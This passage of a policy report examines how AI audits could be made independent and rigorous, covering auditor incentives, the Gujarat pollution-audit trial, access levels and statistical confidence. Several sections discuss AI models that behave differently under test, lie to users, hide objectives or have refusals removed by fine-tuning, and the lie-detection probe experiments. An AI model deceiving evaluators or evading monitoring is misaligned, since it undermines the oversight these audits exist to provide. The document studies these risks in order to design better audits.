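The Act is more explicit about testing than the Illinois law. Every provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale, against measures and probability thresholds the provider has defined in advance. A notified body can demand more evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. If other reasonable ways of checking have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. The Act therefore provides for outside testing as a fallback. The hiring-software vendor must test too, but it chooses its own thresholds,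 and no outsider has to review the results before sale.

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses, to December 2027, and by a year for products, to August 2028. General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessment. Under the Code of Practice, independent evaluators should test the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

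| Law or bill | Who examines | What the examiner has to judge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | Audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | An independent auditor | Compliance, with federal minimum requirements for frameworks | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | A licensed IVO | Whether safeguards are adequate | Bill |
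| Great American AI Act | A licensed IVO | Compliance and adequacy together | Discussion draft |
| ASSURE Act | Evaluators the state assigns | Independent oversight from inside the company | Bill |
| EU, most listed uses | The provider | Conformity with the AI Act | From December 2027 |
| EU, some biometrics | A notified body | Conformity with the AI Act, with its own tests if needed | From December 2027 |

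### Whether there is anything to audit against

Critics of mandatory audits object that nobody has agreed on what a good AI audit should check. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls while California and dozens of countries pursue mandates. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Existing standards explain how to collect and document evidence, but not how many attempts to bypass a safeguard are enough. Without shared criteria, one auditor could pass a system that another would fail, and a developer could hire the more lenient auditor.

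The usual reply is that mandates lead people to develop criteria, and the history of financial auditing supports this. The US mandated financial audits before the profession had formal auditing standards. In 1938, investigators found that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. Auditors had approved the accounts without visiting the warehouses. The next year, the profession began requiring auditors to observe inventory counts and confirm debts with customers. Better criteria did follow the mandate, but only after a large fraud, and the main improvement was that auditors had to check the goods as well as the records.

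The EU's AI Act prompted European standards bodies to start writing harmonized standards, but the work took longer than planned, and the lack of finished standards was a major reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Imposing a mandate before its criteria are complete may therefore create pressure to delay it. The Omnibus now directs the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.

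Someone must therefore be assigned to write the criteria by a deadline. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that federal agencies set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day limit for framework requirements is a version of this. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a state commission that would write both minimum compliance criteria and more advanced safety standards for auditors to use. Until such criteria exist, a law could require auditors to publish the ones they used so that others can compare and criticize them.

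The objection is strongest against adequacy assessments, where experts disagree about how much risk remains and how much is tolerable. It is weak against compliance audits, since an auditor doesn't need an international standard to check whether a company ran the test it promised. Many system tests fall in between, because an outsider can already measure how often a model gives a forbidden answer, but nobody has settled what rate should block a release.

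### Turning a legal phrase into a test

Buscemi and colleagues translate the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements and 48 narrower ones, and match these with 66 ways to verify them. Of the 66, 13 are tests and 53 are what they call controls, such as checking that a company keeps logs or has assigned responsibility for a decision. Some of the tests could also be done from records. For adversarial testing, for example, the assessor only has to confirm that the company carried it out. An auditor could therefore complete most of the list without access to the system.

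One of their examples, studied with the truck maker Scania, is a program that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The first four rows of this table follow their method, and the last adds an invented pass mark.

| Step | For the attack detector |
|---|---|
| Legal phrase | An appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity |
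| Narrower requirement | The system withstands deliberate attacks |
| Way to verify it | Testers attack the system and look for weaknesses |
| Specific test | Testers manipulate the messages that keep the vehicle's clocks synchronized |
| Pass mark | At peak network traffic, the system detects at least 95% of 600 attacks, and the 95% confidence interval stays above that level |

A system can fail the test in the last row. If the detector catches 582 of 600 attacks, its detection rate is 97%, with a confidence interval of about 95.3% to 98.1%, and it passes. If testers try only 60 attacks and the detector catches 58, the rate is almost the same, but the interval widens to about 89% to 99%, and the system fails until someone collects more evidence. The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because a program that flagged every message would catch 100% of attacks.

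A legislature shouldn't put the 95% in a statute, because the right number depends on the product and will change as attacks improve. It can require a regulator or standards body to set the number before the test, and require an independent examiner to run the test on the version in use. For the claim about biological weapons, an audit clause could read:

> The auditor shall use requests the developer has not seen to test the released version of each frontier model for its ability to help a person make a biological weapon. The auditor shall report the number of attempts, the methods used and the success rate, and state whether that rate is below the limit the agency set before testing began.

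Under this clause, a developer could still write a vague framework, but the vagueness would no longer determine what the auditor examines.

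## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditors

An auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract can run a demanding test and still write a flattering report. Developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited party directly hires the auditor.

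Auditors chosen and paid by their clients have a reason to be lenient. A client can look for an auditor known for clean reports, so a strict auditor may lose business. If both sides already know the report's conclusion, the client also has no reason to pay for expensive evidence, and auditors who don't gather it can charge less. Brundage and colleagues write that assessors in frontier AI also need developers' cooperation to get access to future models, so they may soften their criticism even if the developer pays them nothing.

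Credit ratings offer some evidence that who pays for an assessment affects its result. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### Removing the auditor's stake

The simplest rules remove an auditor's personal interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the developer, that audit firms separate their auditing from their consulting, and that payment never depend on the findings. Such rules are common in financial auditing but harder to apply to AI, because many frontier AI experts hold shares in the developers, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that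 recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, under a lead auditor with no such ties.

An audit firm can also depend too heavily on one client. In other fields, a common warning level is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, which would be hard for a specialist in frontier AI.

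An auditor who owns no shares in the company and gets no bonus from it may still want to be hired again. Limiting how many years in a row an auditor can serve the same client, known as rotation, reduces this incentive, but each new auditor has to learn how the company works. A public body could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a common pool, or send a second auditor to check some of their work. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India tested these three measures together.

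### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already included some safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

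Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Together with the regulator, the researchers tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 under the old rules as a control group. The new system made four changes:

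- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

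Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors often reported plants as compliant when they were not. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported that 93% of the control plants they measured were within the legal limit, but re-checks found that 59% of the plants were above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the re-checks found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

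The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came mainly from the rules rather than from more honest firms joining the program.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations than on small ones. It threatened closure or ordered a plant's utilities disconnected in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that reporting became more honest, because the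 average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

Because all treated plants got the whole package, nobody can say how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings.

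The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300. Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The most useful finding for AI policy may be how little the old safeguards achieved. Gujarat had certification, rotation and a threat of expulsion, but its auditors still invented data. The regulator gave most reports only a cursory review, so such safeguards might still work if enforced. But the case shows that a register of qualified auditors and a code of conduct don't by themselves prevent widespread false reporting.

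Re-checks should work well for system tests. Suppose an auditor reports that a model gave forbidden help in 18 of 2,000 attempts, but a second tester gets it in 60 of 2,000, using similar requests on the same version. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the regulator would have good reason to question the first auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could have a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access.

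Accuracy bonuses make sense for such measurements but probably not for adequacy assessments, because honest auditors can disagree about them. If their pay depended on agreement, auditors would have an incentive to predict each other's verdicts.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers. If a regulator re-checked one audit in five at random, a developer would have a 33% chance of going five years without a re-check (0.8^5). Re-checking part of every audit would be better. Random assignment of auditors is also harder, because an expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in cybersecurity. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. An agency could draw a lead auditor at random from those qualified, keep that auditor in place for three years,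 and let the auditor bring in specialists.

The effect of an honest report also depends on the penalties a regulator can impose. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, while the maximum fines in Illinois are small for a large developer. Accurate audits may therefore change developers' behavior less than they changed the behavior of Gujarat's dirtiest plants.

### What the new laws require

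Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026 (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). AB 1405 creates a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date bans unregistered people from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". The bill defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). A tester who only measures how a model behaves may therefore not have to register.

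To register, auditors must describe their services, certifications and methods, but they don't have to pass an examination. Under the conduct rules, they can't audit their own work, have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

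The limit on auditors going to work for their clients is weak. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only prohibits them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and apply for a job at the company a few days later. The state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, can adopt further independence standards and could use them to restore the waiting period.

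The law requires auditors to give their reports to the client but doesn't require them to send copies to the state. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, which makes later re-checks possible, but the law doesn't require any. The agency can investigate when someone reports misconduct, but the client is unlikely to complain about a lenient audit. The best source of complaints may well be the audit firms' own employees, whom the law protects when they report violations.

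The second law, SB 813, gives the same agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria and procedures for designating IVOs, but sets no deadline for designating the first one. An earlier version of the bill gave the agency's role to a state commission. IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year they must report on their methods and any changes in funding that affect their independence.

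Companies don't have to hire an IVO, but one might want to because a court considering a claim of harm may treat an audit that followed a recognized standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. That gives the company another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

| Remedy | Gujarat trial | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the client | Not part of the trial | Bans interests likely to impair independence | IVOs must manage conflicts |
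| No pay tied to a favorable result | Flat fee, then accuracy pay | No explicit ban, but probably covered by the independence rule | Yes |
| Assignment by an outside body | Yes, at random | No | No |
| Payment from a common pool | Yes | No | No |
| Rotation | Existing three-year limit | No | No |
| Routine re-checks | 20% of readings | No | No |
| Limits on later employment | Not part of the trial | Only during the audit | None specified |

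California has adopted mainly the rules about auditors' personal interests and left out most of what Gujarat added. A regulator could perhaps add re-checks by regulation, but stopping clients from choosing their own auditors would probably require a new law.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. As introduced, HB 797 would have let the state's information technology agency license IVOs (VPAP's *HB797* (2026)). The final act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and report by November 1, 2026. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. Legislators budgeted $25,000 for this work (Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026)). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, hopes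 that legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*).

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would both rely on licensed IVOs. Licensing, unlike registration alone, can keep out unqualified auditors. But under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire the IVO, so licensed organizations could compete for business by being lenient. Of these proposals, only California's ASSURE Act would have the state assign the evaluators.

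Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the body that oversees US financial auditors. It would inspect audits, set standards and withdraw credentials. If it could also select some audits to re-check without waiting for a complaint, it would add one of Gujarat's main safeguards even if clients still chose their auditors.

### Finding enough auditors

Few organizations can test a frontier model in depth. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specializes in studying deceptive behavior by models, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public funding.

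Whether this is enough depends on the kind of audit. Accounting and law firms can do much of a compliance audit, and a team of eight working four months on each of ten developers would amount to only about 27 full-time jobs. Deeper audits require rarer skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Brundage and colleagues think auditors could soon cover most frontier developers at lower levels of assurance, but not at the highest. They propose training academics to do some of the work and letting specialist groups work as subcontractors to larger firms.

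Strict independence rules can worsen the shortage of auditors. A two-year ban on hiring from developers, for instance, could exclude many of the people who know how a frontier model is trained. The shortage also weakens competition, because a developer that dislikes one auditor's findings may have few alternatives. That could protect a strict auditor from being replaced, but it could also keep a poor one in business.

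Most assessment organizations rely on philanthropy and payments from developers. A levy on developers could replace those payments without costing them much. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with $10 billion in sales would pay $10 million a year. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a multi-month audit with substantial access to internal information would cost $1 million or more. The agency managing the levy fund would have to resist pressure from the industry and politicians.

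Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay the auditors, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This would work better for ordinary losses than for catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion.

Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the state agency's August 2025 estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law allows registration fees to cover reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split the low estimate equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could drive out small nonprofits. California would do better to pay part of the cost from general taxes or charge larger auditors more.

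### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies. Anthropic would give them about the same access as its own risk teams and let them publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

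The main advantage of having evaluators on site is that they can talk to staff. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to staff, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. An evaluator on site may hear that a test was canceled and can ask an engineer why.

But the same contact can make evaluators reluctant to criticize their hosts. Chiodo describes them getting a badge and a desk, joining the staff for Friday drinks and making friends. Lilian Edwards, emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects redactions to depend on politics and commercial interests.

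US regulators already place inspectors inside nuclear plants and the largest banks, and their experience supports both sides. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at plants for decades, but it limits how long they can stay at one site. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners were often too deferential to the banks they supervised.

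A public agency should employ the evaluators, decide their pay and promotion, and assign them to a different developer every two or three years. It should bar them from working for a developer for at least a year after they stop evaluating it, and have a team with no ties to that developer repeat some of their tests. The agency should also see the full text of every report and rule on disputed redactions, so that the developer can't decide alone what the public learns.

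Staffing could limit how many developers this model can cover. Placing ten evaluators at each of ten developers would take 100 people, a large share of the specialists available in early 2026. A legislature could start with the two or three most advanced developers and rely on periodic audits for the rest.

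## Giving auditors access and testing the system

A developer can weaken even an independent audit by limiting what the auditor sees. The findings also depend on which tests the auditor chooses and how many they run.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a vendor says that its software for ranking job applicants is unbiased. An auditor could check that claim in seven steps.

1. Fix the claim and the criterion. "Unbiased" can mean many things, so the auditor might restate the claim as "the software shortlists women at no less than 80% of the rate for men". Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and pass marks before anyone sees results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.
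2. Agree on access. A written agreement should say what the auditor may examine, for how long, who can see the tests and what the auditor may publish. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.
3. Identify the exact version. The auditor records the model's build number, its settings, and the filters and other software around it. Comparing statistical patterns in the answers of the tested model and the one on sale can reveal a substitution.
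4. Draw the sample. The auditor, not the vendor, should choose the cases, and they should resemble the applicants and jobs that the software handles in practice.
5. Run the tests. The vendor should promise not to view, keep or train on the test material. The auditor can also plant "canary" text in it, so that a later model that reproduces this text gives away that it trained on the tests.
6. Estimate the uncertainty, which depends mostly on how many cases the auditor tested.
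7. Report the scope, anything left out and why, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommended fixes. The vendor may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should keep a record of its objections. The report should also say which changes to the software would make the conclusions out of date.

For a frontier model, the claims an audit tests will often come from the developer's own safety documents. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the testing organization Apollo Research, proposes that evaluators inside companies try to verify or falsify such claims one by one. This gives an audit a clear question, but auditors also need the freedom to widen the scope, because a developer may have made no claim about the most serious problem.

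### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what it allows an auditor to do. In the table, activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input, and gradients show how small changes to the input or the model would change the output. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further.

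| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Standard test sets, attacks by hand, automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Attacks guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any process on the model without copying it | Attacks using gradients, study of activations, fine-tuning |
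| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | The same, plus a copy to work on |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Checks of the company's methods, and tests aimed at what it missed |

In early 2024, outside audits of leading proprietary models were mainly black-box, as far as the public knew. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was too limited for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger. They can't test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

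Auditors who can fine-tune a model may find risks that they would miss by only prompting it. A model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon but still contain the knowledge, and fine-tuning it on a few examples may remove the refusals. This matters if customers can fine-tune the model or thieves can take the weights.

Google argued the opposite in 2021, when it lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but later experiments suggest that it holds for simple questions about average performance. Companies also object that deep access exposes trade secrets. De facto white-box access partly addresses this objection, because auditors work through an interface and never hold the weights.

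An audit also depends on how much auditors know about the model and how long they have to test it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information and time as separate terms to negotiate. It reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor with a month can design new tests and repeat those that went wrong. Even black-box testing improves if the developer switches off the safety filters, shows the model's written reasoning or supplies a version trained without refusals.

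The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying what that is. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with significantly greater capabilities.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or when the release decision depends on the result.

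They believe these match the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. If so, a developer could call black-box access best practice, so a drafter who wants auditors to have more access should specify it.

Much of the access so far has been voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A month later, the company began giving a team from METR "employee-like access", and METR is to publish its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the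 employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

Readers of an audit report can't judge such differences unless the auditor describes them. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask evaluators to disclose their methods, what access they had and the terms of the evaluation. A law could require the same of every auditor at almost no cost.

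### How much access, data and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors gain from deeper access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform three auditing tasks. For each task, they varied the depth of the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could use and the number of parameters it had. They used the number of parameters to measure the auditor's computing power, or compute.

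One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries and the model's responses to estimate the gap. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the probe was reasonably large. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the outputs alone gave quite accurate estimates. This makes sense because the gap is itself a difference between two averages of outputs.

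Another task was to detect manipulated answers. A dishonest vendor could answer a query about one applicant with the model's answer for someone else. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, replacing each answer with one from a similar input that the model had placed in the opposite class. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

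When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no prediction, it scored about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. This brought the average to about 0.69, so an auditor with typical resources would still miss many swaps. A vendor might also falsify the internal readings, although faking several consistent layers is harder than faking a single answer.

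The remaining task tested whether the probes could detect when a language model was lying. The researchers used transcripts from four open-weight models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In some transcripts, the model had hidden instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probes received the question and the reply but not those instructions.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98.

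| Task | More data | More compute | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect manipulated answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Detect lies like those in training | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then hardly at all |

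The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models under pressure gave a different answer from their usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Adding training transcripts often slightly worsened performance on new kinds of lies, probably because the probe learned details specific to the lies in its training data. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should say what kinds of lies it was trained on.

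The value of access also varied between models. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.78 on the Mistral model and 0.91 on the Gemma model. A regulator that tested its access rules on Gemma might require too little access for Mistral.

These experiments are simpler than a real audit. The classifiers had only five inputs, and the researchers knew the right answers when they trained the probes. The experiments also tested only the reading of hidden layers, not fine-tuning, gradients or access to training data, which are central to Casper and colleagues' argument. Goyal and colleagues do mention an earlier exercise in which a team that had access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

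Still, the results suggest that the access a law gives auditors should depend on what they are trying to find out. A regulator that wants to know whether hiring software favors one group should insist on testing many realistic cases and may not need the vendor's code. If the vendor refuses deeper access, the auditor can ask for more queries instead. More queries won't solve the problem if the regulator suspects that the vendor is falsifying answers, because in the experiment no number of yes-or-no outputs helped.

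### How much a result can prove

Suppose the hiring software selects 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio is 0.22/0.30, or 0.73. US guidelines on employee selection have used 0.80 as a benchmark for adverse impact since 1978. A common approximation for the 95% interval around the logarithm of the ratio is

ln(0.733) ± 1.96 × √(1/66 − 1/300 + 1/120 − 1/400)

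Converted back into a ratio, the interval is about 0.57 to 0.95. It is entirely below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between men and women. But it includes 0.80, so the auditor can't be confident that the underlying ratio is below the benchmark. At the same selection rates, the auditor would need about nine times as many applicants to bring the top of the interval just under 0.80.

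If a smaller employer uses the same software and it selects 12 of 40 men and 7 of 32 women, the ratio is again 0.73, but the interval runs from about 0.33 to 1.64. The software could be selecting women at about a third of the men's rate or at more than one and a half times the men's rate. If both audit reports gave only the ratio, a reader would think the evidence was equally strong.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency that covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies. Overall, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. For mid-salary jobs, however, women reached shortlists at 0.786 times the men's rate, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 times. This shows that the rates differed, but not that the true ratio was below 0.80. For non-binary candidates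 the ratio was 0.295, but the sample included only 285 of them. The paper reports the ratios, significance tests and group sizes together, so readers can judge how reliable each result is.

The more subgroups an auditor checks, the more likely it is that at least one will show a disparity by chance. If an auditor tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level and none has a real disparity, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The auditor should name the most important comparisons in advance and treat any other disparity as a reason for further testing.

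Missing records also limited the Barcelona audit. Nearly a quarter of the entries lacked the candidate's gender, and nobody had recorded which candidates the search software left out of its results. The vendor did not reveal how its software matched candidates to jobs. Galdón-Clavell could measure who reached the shortlist, but these gaps meant she couldn't fully separate the software's effect from that of the staff who used it.

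By contrast, auditors testing for dangerous capabilities may often see no failures at all. As in the biological weapons example, 3,000 trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, since a model that failed that often would pass them all about 5% of the time (0.999^3000). The auditor would need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630.

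The trials also have to be independent. An auditor might reach 3,000 by sending 30 requests 100 times each. If the model either always refuses or always answers each request, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit for similar requests is nearly 10%. A report should give the number of distinct requests as well as the number of trials.

These calculations assume that the system behaves in the audit as it does in normal use. A system may behave differently under test, and more trials can't correct for that because they take place under the same test conditions. The auditor's verdict should describe what happened under stated conditions, for example "gave no forbidden help in 3,000 test requests", rather than call the system safe. Where possible, the auditor should compare the test results with records of real use. If the developer did not provide those records, the auditor should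 note this in the report.

Testing only the finished model also misses risks from a company's earlier internal use of it, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Charnock and colleagues' levels describe access to one model, while AALs also cover how thoroughly the auditor examined the company.

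| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Grey-box access, safety documents, staff interviews | Gaps between policy and practice, selectively reported tests | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs |
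| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rule. Both statements could be true of a company that was hiding a more dangerous model. The auditor could confidently rule out a major hidden training run only at AAL-3 or above.

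Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year.

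The levels would be useful in legislation because they describe what an auditor has to do, which the word "audit" does not. The Illinois audit could fall short of even AAL-1, since the auditor may never query a model. But a single number can hide an uneven audit, such as one in which the auditor interviews dozens of staff but has only three days with the model. A report should list access, time and methods separately, alongside the level.

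### The Hugging Face investigation

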